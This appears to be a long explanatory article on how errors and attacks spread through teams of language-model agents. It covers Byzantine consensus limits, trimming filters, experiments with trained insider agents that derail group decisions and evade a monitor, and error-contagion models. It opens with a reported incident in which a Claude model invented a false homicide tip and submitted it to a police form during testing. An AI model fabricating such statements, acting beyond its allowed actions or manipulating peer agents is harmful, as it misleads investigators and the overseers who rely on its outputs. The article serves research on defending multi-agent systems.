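On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. No attacker was involved. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form.

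The first failure was in the instructions. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions." The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Better authentication would have made no difference, because the instructions came from the right people and arrived unaltered.

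The news then took almost three months to reach the police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." The tip had been in the logs all along, but no one would learn of it from them until a person or a monitoring program checked them.

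Another channel to the police was a public form that accepts messages from strangers. The site's records showed the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. This kept a false statement out of a homicide investigation, but the police also had no chance to notice the problem themselves.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and the others it covers as having had minimal real-world impact. The published accounts describe one model working alone, so the case shows how instructions and reports between people and an agent can fail, but not how an error spreads through a team. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

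## Why do attacks so often stop agents from agreeing?

A dishonest agent can usually block a decision more easily than it can choose one. If all the honest agents must reach the same answer, the attacker can block agreement by keeping just one of them from accepting it, but to impose an answer it has to persuade them all. The outcome also depends heavily on the task. Attacks mostly cause deadlock in games where agents must settle on the same number. When agents debate a factual question and then vote, the group nearly always gives an answer, and a successful attack makes that answer wrong.

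### How many dishonest agents can a group survive?

If too many agents are dishonest, no set of rules can guarantee that the honest ones will agree. Lamport and colleagues show this with three generals, one of whom is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants by unsigned message. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

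Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. There are two possible explanations.

- Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander's order. Lieutenant 1 then has to attack.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders. The lieutenants then have to do the same thing as each other.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so the only safe rule is to attack in both. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 receives an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

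Larger groups have the same problem whenever a third or more of their members are traitors. To see why, suppose that six generals had a method of withstanding two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would still work, which contradicts the three-general result. In general, agreement among $N$ agents, $B$ of them Byzantine, is possible only if

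$$N \geq 3B + 1.$$

The limit is the same even if the generals only need to attack at roughly the same time.

If one of four generals is a traitor, the loyal ones can still agree on an order. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, who tell each other what they received and follow the majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the commander's true order and one true report against one false report. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same conclusion. The lieutenants also need a default order, such as retreat, in case the traitor sends nothing. The procedure takes nine messages. With seven generals and two traitors, the lieutenants must also pass on reports of reports, which raises the total to 156.

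Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants will discover this when they compare them, and both can fall back on the same default. With signed messages, loyal lieutenants can agree on how to respond to a commander no matter how many traitors there are.

A signature proves who sent a value but not that the value is true, so signatures help less when the group has to combine everyone's own values, and the honest agents still need a majority. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, found that signatures lower the minimum group size for withstanding $B$ dishonest agents from $3B+1$ to $2B+1$, so a group of seven can withstand three instead of two. Their signatures only had to withstand random faults, but a group facing an attacker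 would need cryptographic ones.

The shape of the network imposes a second limit. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut some of the others off from each other. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that $B$ must be smaller than half the connectivity. Suppose two agents can reach each other only through two relays, one of which lies. The recipient gets two conflicting versions of each message and can't tell which is right. If there were a third, honest relay, the recipient could accept the version that two relays agree on. In general, withstanding $B$ liars takes at least $2B+1$ separate routes.

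The invoice team is a star, which has a connectivity of one, so under the limit it can't tolerate even one Byzantine agent. Adding honest agents to the star doesn't help, because all their messages to each other pass through the orchestrator. Dolev's condition applies to networks with two-way links. Tseng and Vaidya (2012) point out in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that the condition isn't necessary when some links work only one way.

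Both limits concern the number of dishonest agents and assume that channels are reliable. Lamport and colleagues assume that messages arrive intact, that recipients know who sent them, and that recipients notice when one is missing. An attacker on a channel can break all of these assumptions without compromising any agent.

The limits also assume that the designer can keep $B$ small. This is reasonable for machine parts that break independently, but less so for agents that run on the same model and may all follow the same planted instruction. A single document containing that instruction could compromise a majority of the team at once.

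### Trimming the extremes

Agents that must agree on a number can limit the damage from false reports without identifying which agents sent them. Each agent collects the reported values, discards the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest, and chooses its next value using only the rest.

Suppose nine agents report 0, 20, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24 and 50, and at most two of them are dishonest. Discarding the two lowest values (0 and 20) and the two highest (24 and 50) leaves 20, 21, 22, 22 and 23, which average 21.6. If the dishonest agents reported 0 and 50, this also discards two honest values, 20 and 24, but that does little harm because the remaining honest values are close to them.

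The method works because any false value that survives must lie within the honest range. If one of the $B$ liars' values survives, at most $B-1$ of the $B$ values discarded above it can be false, so at least one must be honest. The same is true of the $B$ values discarded below it.

The benefit of trimming is clearer when the liars push in the same direction. If both report 50 and the other seven values are 20, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23 and 24, the plain average is 28, which is higher than any honest value. Trimming leaves 21, 22, 22, 23 and 24, which average 22.4. The same five numbers would remain if both liars reported 24, so they gain nothing by exaggerating beyond that. However, the filter does not remove the influence of a lie that stays within the honest range.

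Liars can also send different values to different peers. If the two liars report 20 to some agents and 24 to others, the trimmed averages are 21 and 22.4. The honest agents still disagree after one round, but the largest gap between them has shrunk from 4 to 1.4. If every agent can message every other and $N$ is at least $3B+1$, repeating the process shrinks the gap further.

### Failure within the safe limits

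The classical limits describe what a well-designed protocol can achieve. Language-model agents that have only a goal and a list of other agents' proposals may do much worse. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 honest agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while a varying number of attackers pushed some of them toward higher numbers and others toward lower ones. The agents ran on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and saw only the previous round's proposals.

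With 15 honest agents, the formula allows up to seven attackers, but agreement became much rarer well before that point. In one set of tests, the honest agents agreed in 70 percent of runs with no attackers, 10 percent with two and 30 percent with four. Each condition had only ten runs, so the higher rate with four attackers than with two is probably noise. Extra time didn't help groups facing six attackers, which never agreed within 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

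These failures don't contradict the theory, which guarantees that a successful method exists but doesn't guarantee that every group will find one. When Anand and Pappas added a trimming filter to the agents' inputs, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. The filter also worked without being set to the exact number of attackers. When it discarded the six highest and six lowest values, agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four attackers. Without it, they agreed in 60, 30 and 20 percent of runs, respectively.

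The filter helped even with zero attackers, when there were no lies to remove, so much of its benefit may come from showing each agent fewer, more tightly clustered numbers.

Anand and Pappas acknowledge that their attackers didn't know about the filter and pushed toward extreme values, which it discards. An attacker proposing numbers within the honest range could evade it. The filter also kept working with more attackers than the theory allows. They attribute this to weak attackers, since the theoretical limit is for the worst possible ones. In a network with fewer links, the filter added little, because honest agents usually agreed without it as long as the number of attackers was within the theoretical limit.

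The experiment also counted any shared number as a success, whether or not an honest agent had proposed it. Trimming normally keeps the result in the honest range because each agent then averages what is left, but a language model may not average. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this with eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters by measuring how confident each was in a claim before and after hearing a peer's view. If an agent starts with confidence $x$, hears $y$ and moves to $x'$, the weight it gives the peer is

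$$\lambda = \frac{x' - x}{y - x}.$$

Averaging gives a peer's view a weight ($\lambda$) between 0 and 1, so an agent that starts at 40 percent and hears 60 percent should end up between the two. Dhayalkar found that models sometimes overshot the peer's view, which in this example could mean moving to 70 percent ($\lambda = 1.5$), and sometimes moved away from it, which could mean dropping to 35 percent ($\lambda = -0.25$). Filtering what an agent reads therefore doesn't guarantee that its answer will stay within the filtered range. When the answers are numbers, a designer could avoid this problem by having ordinary code calculate the average.

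### Why the number games end in deadlock

Agreement can be fragile even among honest agents. In the games run by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6 percent of the attacker-free runs reached a valid consensus. The success rate in these runs was 67.4 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 15.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. It fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four agents to 33.3 percent in groups of sixteen.

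Suspicion alone made agreement harder. Telling agents that dishonest agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent and made groups take about twice as long to converge, even though every agent in both conditions was honest.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest agents running the larger model. Even one attacker made valid consensus much rarer. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on an illegitimate value. Yet the attackers were weaker than true Byzantine agents because they had to send the same message to everyone, and groups with up to three attackers were still within the classical limit.

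These attackers were told to prevent agreement, and they won if the deadline passed without it, so this isn't evidence that attackers can't steer a group to a wrong value. The two-thirds voting rule also helped them, because refusing to stop delays a decision just as silence does. Any honest agent's starting number counted as valid, so there were few wrong values worth steering toward.

### Do larger models agree more reliably?

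Both studies used small models in a number-picking game, so they are weak evidence of how leading models would choose a plan or an answer. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using a similar game and seven models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it also includes no leading model. Three honest agents, one of them told to be stubborn, had ten rounds to reach the same position between 0 and 20. In the attacked games, a fourth agent that the researchers had trained to disrupt agreement joined as an ordinary member. These are the percentages of games in which the honest agents agreed.

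| Honest agents' model | No attacker | One trained insider |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 26.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.8 | 52.7 |

Five of the seven models agreed more than 92 percent of the time when nobody interfered, so poor agreement among honest agents isn't a general feature of language models. But high agreement without interference gave little protection against an attack. Qwen2.5 32B had one of the best results without an attacker and one of the worst with one. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model held up better under attack than the 24-billion-parameter one. Ju and colleagues trained the insider against Qwen3.5 9B only, so an insider trained against one of the other models might disrupt that model more.

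Giving agents more time helped only a little. In games with four to eight honest agents running Qwen3.5 9B, 62 to 66 percent of attacked groups still hadn't agreed after 50 rounds, compared with 35 to 48 percent of groups without an attacker.

The trimming filter was also much less effective than in Anand and Pappas's experiment, raising agreement under attack from 14.0 to 23.3 percent. The attacker was subtler, which partly explains the difference, but the filter helped only slightly more against a crude attacker that always declared the most distant extreme, raising agreement from 24.4 to 36.5 percent.

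Group size may matter more. In a team of four, each honest agent hears from three others, and discarding the highest and lowest values leaves just one. Anand and Pappas's groups had 15 honest agents, so many honest values remained. Their near-perfect result probably wouldn't hold for the small teams that are common in practice.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on the leading models of late 2026. With no attacker present, they might do much better than the models already tested, since a capable agent could propose that everyone adopt the median. It is harder to guess whether they would keep to that rule while an insider argued against it.

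### When one agent talks the others into a wrong answer

In a second experiment, Ju and colleagues had the same kind of team debate 400 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Three honest agents running Qwen3.5 9B answered each question, discussed it with an insider for three rounds and then voted. The share of correct final answers fell from 68.9 percent without an insider to 25.4 percent with one.

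The vote counted only the honest agents, so the insider's influence came entirely from what it said. The insider ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, less than half the size of the models it was persuading. Most of the effect came from training, since the same model without it lowered accuracy only to 61.0 percent. The trained insider also lowered accuracy on subjects outside its training data, such as medical licensing questions, where the honest agents' accuracy fell from 84.0 to 33.7 percent.

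A language model monitor that read the transcripts identified the insider in only 13.0 percent of debates. It also flagged an agent in 20.5 percent of debates that had no insider, so its flags would be of little use.

Trimming has to be adapted for answers to a question, because they have no highest or lowest value. *Persuasion from Within* tests a version in which each agent ignores the dissenting answer with the least support. This raised accuracy under attack from 25.4 to 46.1 percent. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that each agent instead score the replies it receives, so that dishonest agents can't gain influence just by claiming to be confident. An adaptation of this method reached only 36.8 percent accuracy in Ju and colleagues' debates. Retraining the honest agents on examples of the attack raised accuracy to 68.8 percent, but nobody then retrained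 the insider to overcome the new defence.

An attacker may not need a place in the group. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to get two agents to label a harmful request as safe. They crafted inputs to mislead one agent, whose model they knew, and had no knowledge of its partner. This worked in 98.6 percent of cases when the partner ran the same model and 96.5 percent when it ran Llama 3, but in only 7.6 percent when it ran Vicuna. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current teams. Still, the spread suggests that a group's resistance depends greatly on which models its other agents run.

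#### Honest agents with false information

One misinformed agent can also mislead a group unintentionally. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three members of a team a false passage about the question and told none of them to deceive anyone. They tested three larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) on commonsense, factual and moral questions. For comparison, they took a simple majority vote among three agents that had read the same passages but did not communicate.

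With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse when the debate ended in a vote. Two independent, well-informed agents can outvote a misinformed one, but in a debate they may change their minds first. But when most of the agents were misinformed, debate beat the silent vote by up to 24 points, though Llama 3.3 benefited on only some of the tasks.

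The misinformed agent had more influence than a well-informed peer because it disagreed with the other agents much more often. When there was a disagreement, they were no more likely to adopt its answer than a well-informed peer's. Its influence also depended heavily on speaking order. Peers adopted its answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last and in 0 to 17 percent when it spoke first.

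Speaking last was especially harmful under a rule that made the last speaker's answer the group's decision. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 percentage points more accurate than this rule on moral questions for all three models, and on commonsense questions for GPT-OSS-120B.

These experiments used false passages that GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, two of the three models tested, had both confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer. On the commonsense and moral questions, confirmed passages did three to seven times as much damage to single agents as unconfirmed ones, so everyday misinformation would probably have smaller effects.

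Stronger models resist a mistaken group better than weaker ones, but not reliably. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong group consensus in 34.4 percent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6 percent. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could fall over the course of a debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Agents often abandoned correct answers because they favoured agreement over challenging a peer's faulty reasoning.

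### Which tasks favour deadlock, and which a wrong answer?

The rule for ending the discussion probably matters most. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, a group could decide only if two thirds of all agents voted to stop. Ju and colleagues' debates ended after three rounds, and a majority vote decided the answer. An agent that refuses to change its position can prevent the first kind of group from deciding but can hardly delay the second. Becker and colleagues allowed extra rounds after a tied vote and scored any remaining tie as a wrong answer, so some deadlocks may be hidden in their accuracy figures.

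Whether an attack prevents agreement also depends on the question. When the agents can agree on any number, honest agents have no evidence to argue about and can only react to each other's proposals. One agent that keeps changing its number gives the others a reason to keep changing theirs. On a factual question, honest agents have evidence to rely on, and several may start with the right answer. An attacker needs an argument to change their minds, and a good enough argument can shift the whole group toward the same wrong answer.

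The effect of the attacker's aim is harder to separate from the effect of the task. Ju and colleagues trained the insider in the number game to prevent agreement and the one in the debates to promote a particular wrong answer, so the difference in outcomes could come from either. Liu and colleagues measured both aims on the same task, which provides a partial test. With Llama 2 as the partner, the attack kept the pair from reaching the correct label in 95.1 percent of cases but got both agents to accept the attacker's label in only 57.6 percent. The request could only be labeled harmful or safe, so in most of the other failures the two agents probably never agreed. Even on a question with a right answer, an attacker may find it easier to prevent a good decision than to obtain a specific bad one.

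Warnings can also have opposite effects on the two kinds of task. A warning about dishonest peers lowered agreement by 16 points in Berdoz and colleagues' number game. When Becker and colleagues told agents that the extra information they had received might be unreliable, accuracy rose by up to 18 points in debates where every agent had read a false passage and voting decided the result. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when the passage was true. The comparison isn't exact, because the first warning was about peers and the second was about a document. Still, caution plausibly does more harm when every agent has to match than when a majority is enough.

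A designer can therefore partly choose how a group will fail. Suppose the researcher, coder and reviewer in the invoice team must choose between the daily and the monthly exchange rate, and one of them is compromised. If the choice must be unanimous, the compromised agent can hold up the program indefinitely, but it can't get the wrong rate approved unless it persuades both others. If a majority is enough, it can't block a decision that the honest agents agree on, but it needs to persuade only one of them to get the wrong rate approved. For invoices, the unanimous rule seems safer, because the employee will notice a missing program much sooner than a slightly wrong exchange rate.

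## How does one agent's error spread to the rest?

Suppose the researcher in the invoice team reports that the tax office accepts monthly average exchange rates, when it accepts only daily ones. The orchestrator, the coder and the reviewer soon rely on the same wrong statement, although all three did what the team expected of them. The error spreads through ordinary messages, as information that the next agent needs, while every agent keeps working normally. This differs from the overload cascades that can follow a crash, in which each failure leaves the other agents with more work.

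### A model of spreading errors

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models errors in a team much as epidemiologists model infections. It follows one false claim at a time and counts an agent as having adopted the claim if the agent's output states it or depends on it. A coder that builds the monthly rate into its program has adopted the claim even if it never mentions the rule, but a reviewer that quotes the rule to reject it has not.

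The model uses three quantities:

- *Adoption*, $s_i(t)$, is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$. The average over all agents is the share of the team that the model expects to be in error.
- *Transmission*, $\beta$, is the probability that a message from an agent in error leads the recipient to adopt the claim.
- *Recovery*, $\delta$, is the probability that an agent in error drops the claim in a given round, for example because it forgets the claim or checks it.

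An agent that is free of the error reads a message from each of its peers. Peer $j$ is in error with probability $s_j$, and if so, its message passes the error on with probability $\beta$. The chance that peer $j$ passes on the error is therefore $\beta s_j$. The agent adopts the error if at least one peer passes it on, so if the peers act independently, it remains free of the error with probability $\prod_j (1-\beta s_j)$.

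An agent can be in error next round either because it already was and didn't recover, or because it was free and caught the error from at least one peer. Adding the two possibilities gives the update rule:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the product covers every peer $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads.

For a full mesh, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. If four agents all read each other's messages and one starts in error, the share of agents in error starts at 25 percent.

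In the first round, the agent in error keeps the claim with probability 0.975. Each of the other three hears it from one peer and adopts it with probability 0.37. The average is

$$\frac{0.975 + 3 \times 0.37}{4} \approx 0.52.$$

In the second round, each of those three agents hears from three peers that may all be in error. If it is still free, it escapes all three with probability

$$(1-0.37\times 0.975)(1-0.37\times 0.37)^2 \approx 0.48,$$

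so it adopts the claim with probability 0.52. Including the chance that it was already in error, its total is $0.975 \times 0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.52 \approx 0.69$.

| Round | Agent that started in error | Each other agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 98% | 37% | 52% |
| 2 | 96% | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% | 89% |

If the team keeps talking, the average levels off at about 97 percent. Xie and colleagues define a false consensus as an average that stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds in a row, which excludes mistakes that the agents quickly correct. This team would cross a 75 percent threshold in the second round and stay above it.

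### When does a small error grow?

While few agents are in error, the update rule simplifies, because the risks from different peers roughly add up. An error then grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $A$ describes who reads whose messages and $\rho(A)$ is the network's *spectral radius*. To see what this number measures, count all the routes of a given length that a message could take through the network, including routes that visit the same agent more than once. The spectral radius is the factor by which this count grows, on average, when the routes become one step longer.

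- In a four-agent mesh, a message can go to any of three agents at each step, so the spectral radius is 3.
- In a star with a hub and four other members, a message at the hub has four ways to go, but its next step can only be back to the hub. The number of routes quadruples every two steps, so the spectral radius is 2.
- In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent. No long routes exist, so the spectral radius is 0.

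Early in the spread, the average grows by a factor of about $(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$ per round. For the four-agent mesh this is $0.975 + 0.37 \times 3 = 2.085$, which matches the jump from 25 to 52 percent. Growth slows later because fewer agents are left to adopt the claim.

In this example $\beta\rho(A)$ is 1.11, far above the recovery rate of 0.025. The recovery rate can't exceed 1, so raising it alone could not stop the error from growing at first. Lowering transmission alone would work only if fewer than one in 120 messages passed the error on. Improving both is more realistic. If agents dropped half of their errors each round, the error would die out once $\beta$ fell below about 0.17.

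The growth condition fails for one-way chains. The appendix to *From Spark to Fire* confirms that the chain in the modelling experiment had no backward links, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet 92 percent of the agents were affected. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch, but it seems to arise because the spectral radius measures growth from messages that keep circulating, whereas an error in a chain only has to pass each agent once. The estimated recovery rate for the chain was 0.005, so the first agent would keep an error for an average of 200 rounds, far longer than a typical team runs.

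For a chain, the probability that an error passes from one agent to the next is a more useful measure. Xie and colleagues estimated this probability at $\beta = 0.92$ for their chain, so an error would survive four handoffs in a row about 72 percent of the time ($0.92^4$).

#### How far to trust the model

The estimates come from teams of five agents that talked for five rounds, with 20 runs for each topology. To get a clean signal, Xie and colleagues tracked a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as affected if it repeated the codeword. This measured how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept a false claim. The model's predictions were typically within three to seven percentage points of the observed averages, but they fitted two parameters to four data points, so a close match isn't strong evidence that the model is right.

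The fit was worse on records of actual attacks, with a typical error of about 17 points. The recovery rate also seems hard to estimate. For undefended AutoGen teams in a mesh, one analysis of attack records gave 0.002 and another gave 0.10. Xie and colleagues describe the growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The assumption that peers are independent is also doubtful. If three agents repeat what the researcher told them, a fourth agent hears one source three times. The model counts this as three separate chances for the error to spread, which is too pessimistic if the fourth agent recognises the common source, but may be realistic if it takes the repetition as confirmation.

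### What happened in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a single false claim in teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. In five of them (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), the claim reached every agent in every run. In LangChain, it reached an average of 89.2 percent of agents. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

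Topology mainly affected how fast the error spread. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it reached the whole team at once after the hub adopted it, and in meshes it reached everyone within three steps. The teams were small, though, so only two or three more agents had to adopt the error for it to reach everyone.

The researchers had full access to the teams when they planted these claims. In a separate experiment, they had only the access of an outside attacker, who can insert a message but can't change the agents. A plainly stated false claim then rarely reached the final output. The one clear exception was MetaGPT on a set of maths problems, where the rate was 46.7 percent. When the researchers made the claim look credible, it reached the final output in 32 to 52 percent of runs in CrewAI and 77 to 100 percent in every other framework.

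Whether an error spreads therefore depends not only on which agents are connected but also, heavily, on how believable the claim looks to the recipient. A single value of $\beta$ for each topology leaves out much of what determines spread. An honest agent's mistake may be especially likely to spread, because it usually arrives as routine work from the agent assigned to do that work.

#### Errors that start at the hub

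Where an error started made a large difference in the two star-shaped teams.

| Framework | Share in error when the hub started it | Share in error when a worker started it |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that LangGraph's supervisor prevents errors from spreading between workers. This is plausible, because workers in a star network can affect each other only through the hub. But each team had four agents, so a single worker in error is 25 percent of the team. If the averages of 10 and 16 percent are shares of agents, many workers never used the false claim in their own output. Some of the apparent containment would then come from cases where there was no error to spread.

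The gap is also much larger than the model predicts. With the values estimated from attacks on LangGraph ($\beta = 0.47$ and no recovery), an error that starts at one worker should affect more than half of a four-agent team after two rounds and eventually all of it. One likely reason is that the model uses the same transmission rate in both directions, even though workers receive the hub's messages as instructions and the hub receives theirs as reports that it can use, question or ignore.

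In the invoice team, a mistake by the orchestrator would therefore probably do more damage than the same mistake by the reviewer. The researcher is harder to assess because, although it is also a worker, the orchestrator needs its answers and has little basis for ignoring them.

#### Errors that last

The later someone corrects an error, the more work they have to undo. Xie and colleagues found that an average of 1.0 rounds of work contained the error when someone intervened at step 2, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They call the underlying problem consensus inertia, meaning that a team becomes harder to correct as more of its work builds on the error.

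The measurement supports only part of that idea. It counts errors that built up before the correction, so it would rise with time even if every correction worked perfectly. It doesn't measure how often late corrections fail.

The phantom contact list in AI Village is better evidence of resistance, because the agents kept looking for it despite repeated corrections. Reid and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list by searching its own mailbox, and anything it found could have looked like further evidence that a list had existed. They also note that the agents ran on models from different companies, so a mix of models didn't prevent the error from spreading. This was a single incident, so it doesn't show how common such resistance is.

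### Why don't the other agents catch it?

In the simplest case, an error spreads because agents use what they receive without questioning it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) illustrates this with an invented case at a manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. Each decision would be sensible if the forecast were right. The later decisions also make the forecast look better supported, because the planning agent sees both a high forecast and a large order of materials.

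Some experimental evidence supports this account. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report cites a study by Barrak of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Some of the newest models resist unsupported claims from other agents, but that may not help much in a pipeline, where most of what an agent receives is the result of another agent's task.

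#### Shared blind spots

A reviewing agent may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Most teams run all their agents on one model, which saves effort but gives the agents the same gaps in knowledge. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing among three wrong options would match only a third of the time.

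A blind spot shared by two agents can remove most of the benefit of having one check the other. Suppose the coder makes a mistake in 10 percent of programs and the reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the coder's mistakes, 1 percent of programs go out with an undetected mistake. If half of the coder's mistakes come from a blind spot that the reviewer shares, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 5.5 percent of programs go out with an undetected mistake.

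#### Two routes to a false consensus

Agents with the same blind spots can reach a false consensus without any discussion, because they all start with the same wrong answer. Agents that start with different answers can also talk each other into a wrong one. Reid and colleagues attribute this partly to training that makes models agreeable toward users. Each agent that gives in adds to the apparent majority, which puts more pressure on those that still disagree.

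Shared blind spots and conformity look the same in a team's final answers, but they need different remedies. Using a variety of models helps with shared blind spots, while having agents commit to an answer before they see anyone else's helps with conformity. A designer can tell which problem a team has by recording the agents' answers before and after they talk. If most were already wrong beforehand, discussion isn't the main cause.

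### When nobody checks the whole

Agents may also fail to catch an error because none of them treats the finished product as its responsibility. In people, psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, as when each bystander at an accident assumes that someone else will help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it explains why teams of agents sometimes act less safely than one agent running the same model. The experiments included no attacks or planted errors.

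In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that it should catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to catch fewer cases or spend more. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95 percent target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

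Srinivasan and colleagues compared programs for detecting sepsis written by a single agent with ones written by a team of one manager and eight coders, where each coder wrote one part. They tested five Claude models, running each about 30 times in each setup. The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, and the gap was largest for the most capable models.

| Model | Cases caught by the team, compared with a single agent |
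|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points fewer |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points fewer |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points fewer |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points fewer |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point fewer |

The models ranked differently on a second task, in which agents built a program that recommended news articles and had to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how safely a team will act from how one member acts alone, or from how the team did on another task.

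#### Testing, noticing and fixing

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that the program was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than single agents to do these things. A coder could finish its own part correctly without running the whole program. Coders that saw a problem outside their part sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

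Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. Adjusting for whether a run included testing, noticing and fixing shrank the difference to 3.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for diffusion of responsibility. The Claude model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to quote evidence for them. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The safety and cost goals also conflicted, so a lower safety score may partly reflect a different choice between them.

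An agent should usually stay within its assignment, because one that rewrites other agents' work whenever it disagrees could do a lot of damage. Developers also train models to follow instructions closely. Problems arise when every agent does only its own part and no agent is responsible for the whole.

The results may help explain why the estimated recovery rates in *From Spark to Fire* are so low. A team can drop an error only if some agent tests the claim or the finished work. If no agent has that job, an error may survive even though every agent could find it.

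#### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the teams. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any part of it. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows each change's average improvement over the unchanged team in the sepsis task, and how much of that improvement the researchers could attribute to more testing, noticing and fixing.

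| Change | More cases caught | Share due to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Both | 31.8 points | 62% |
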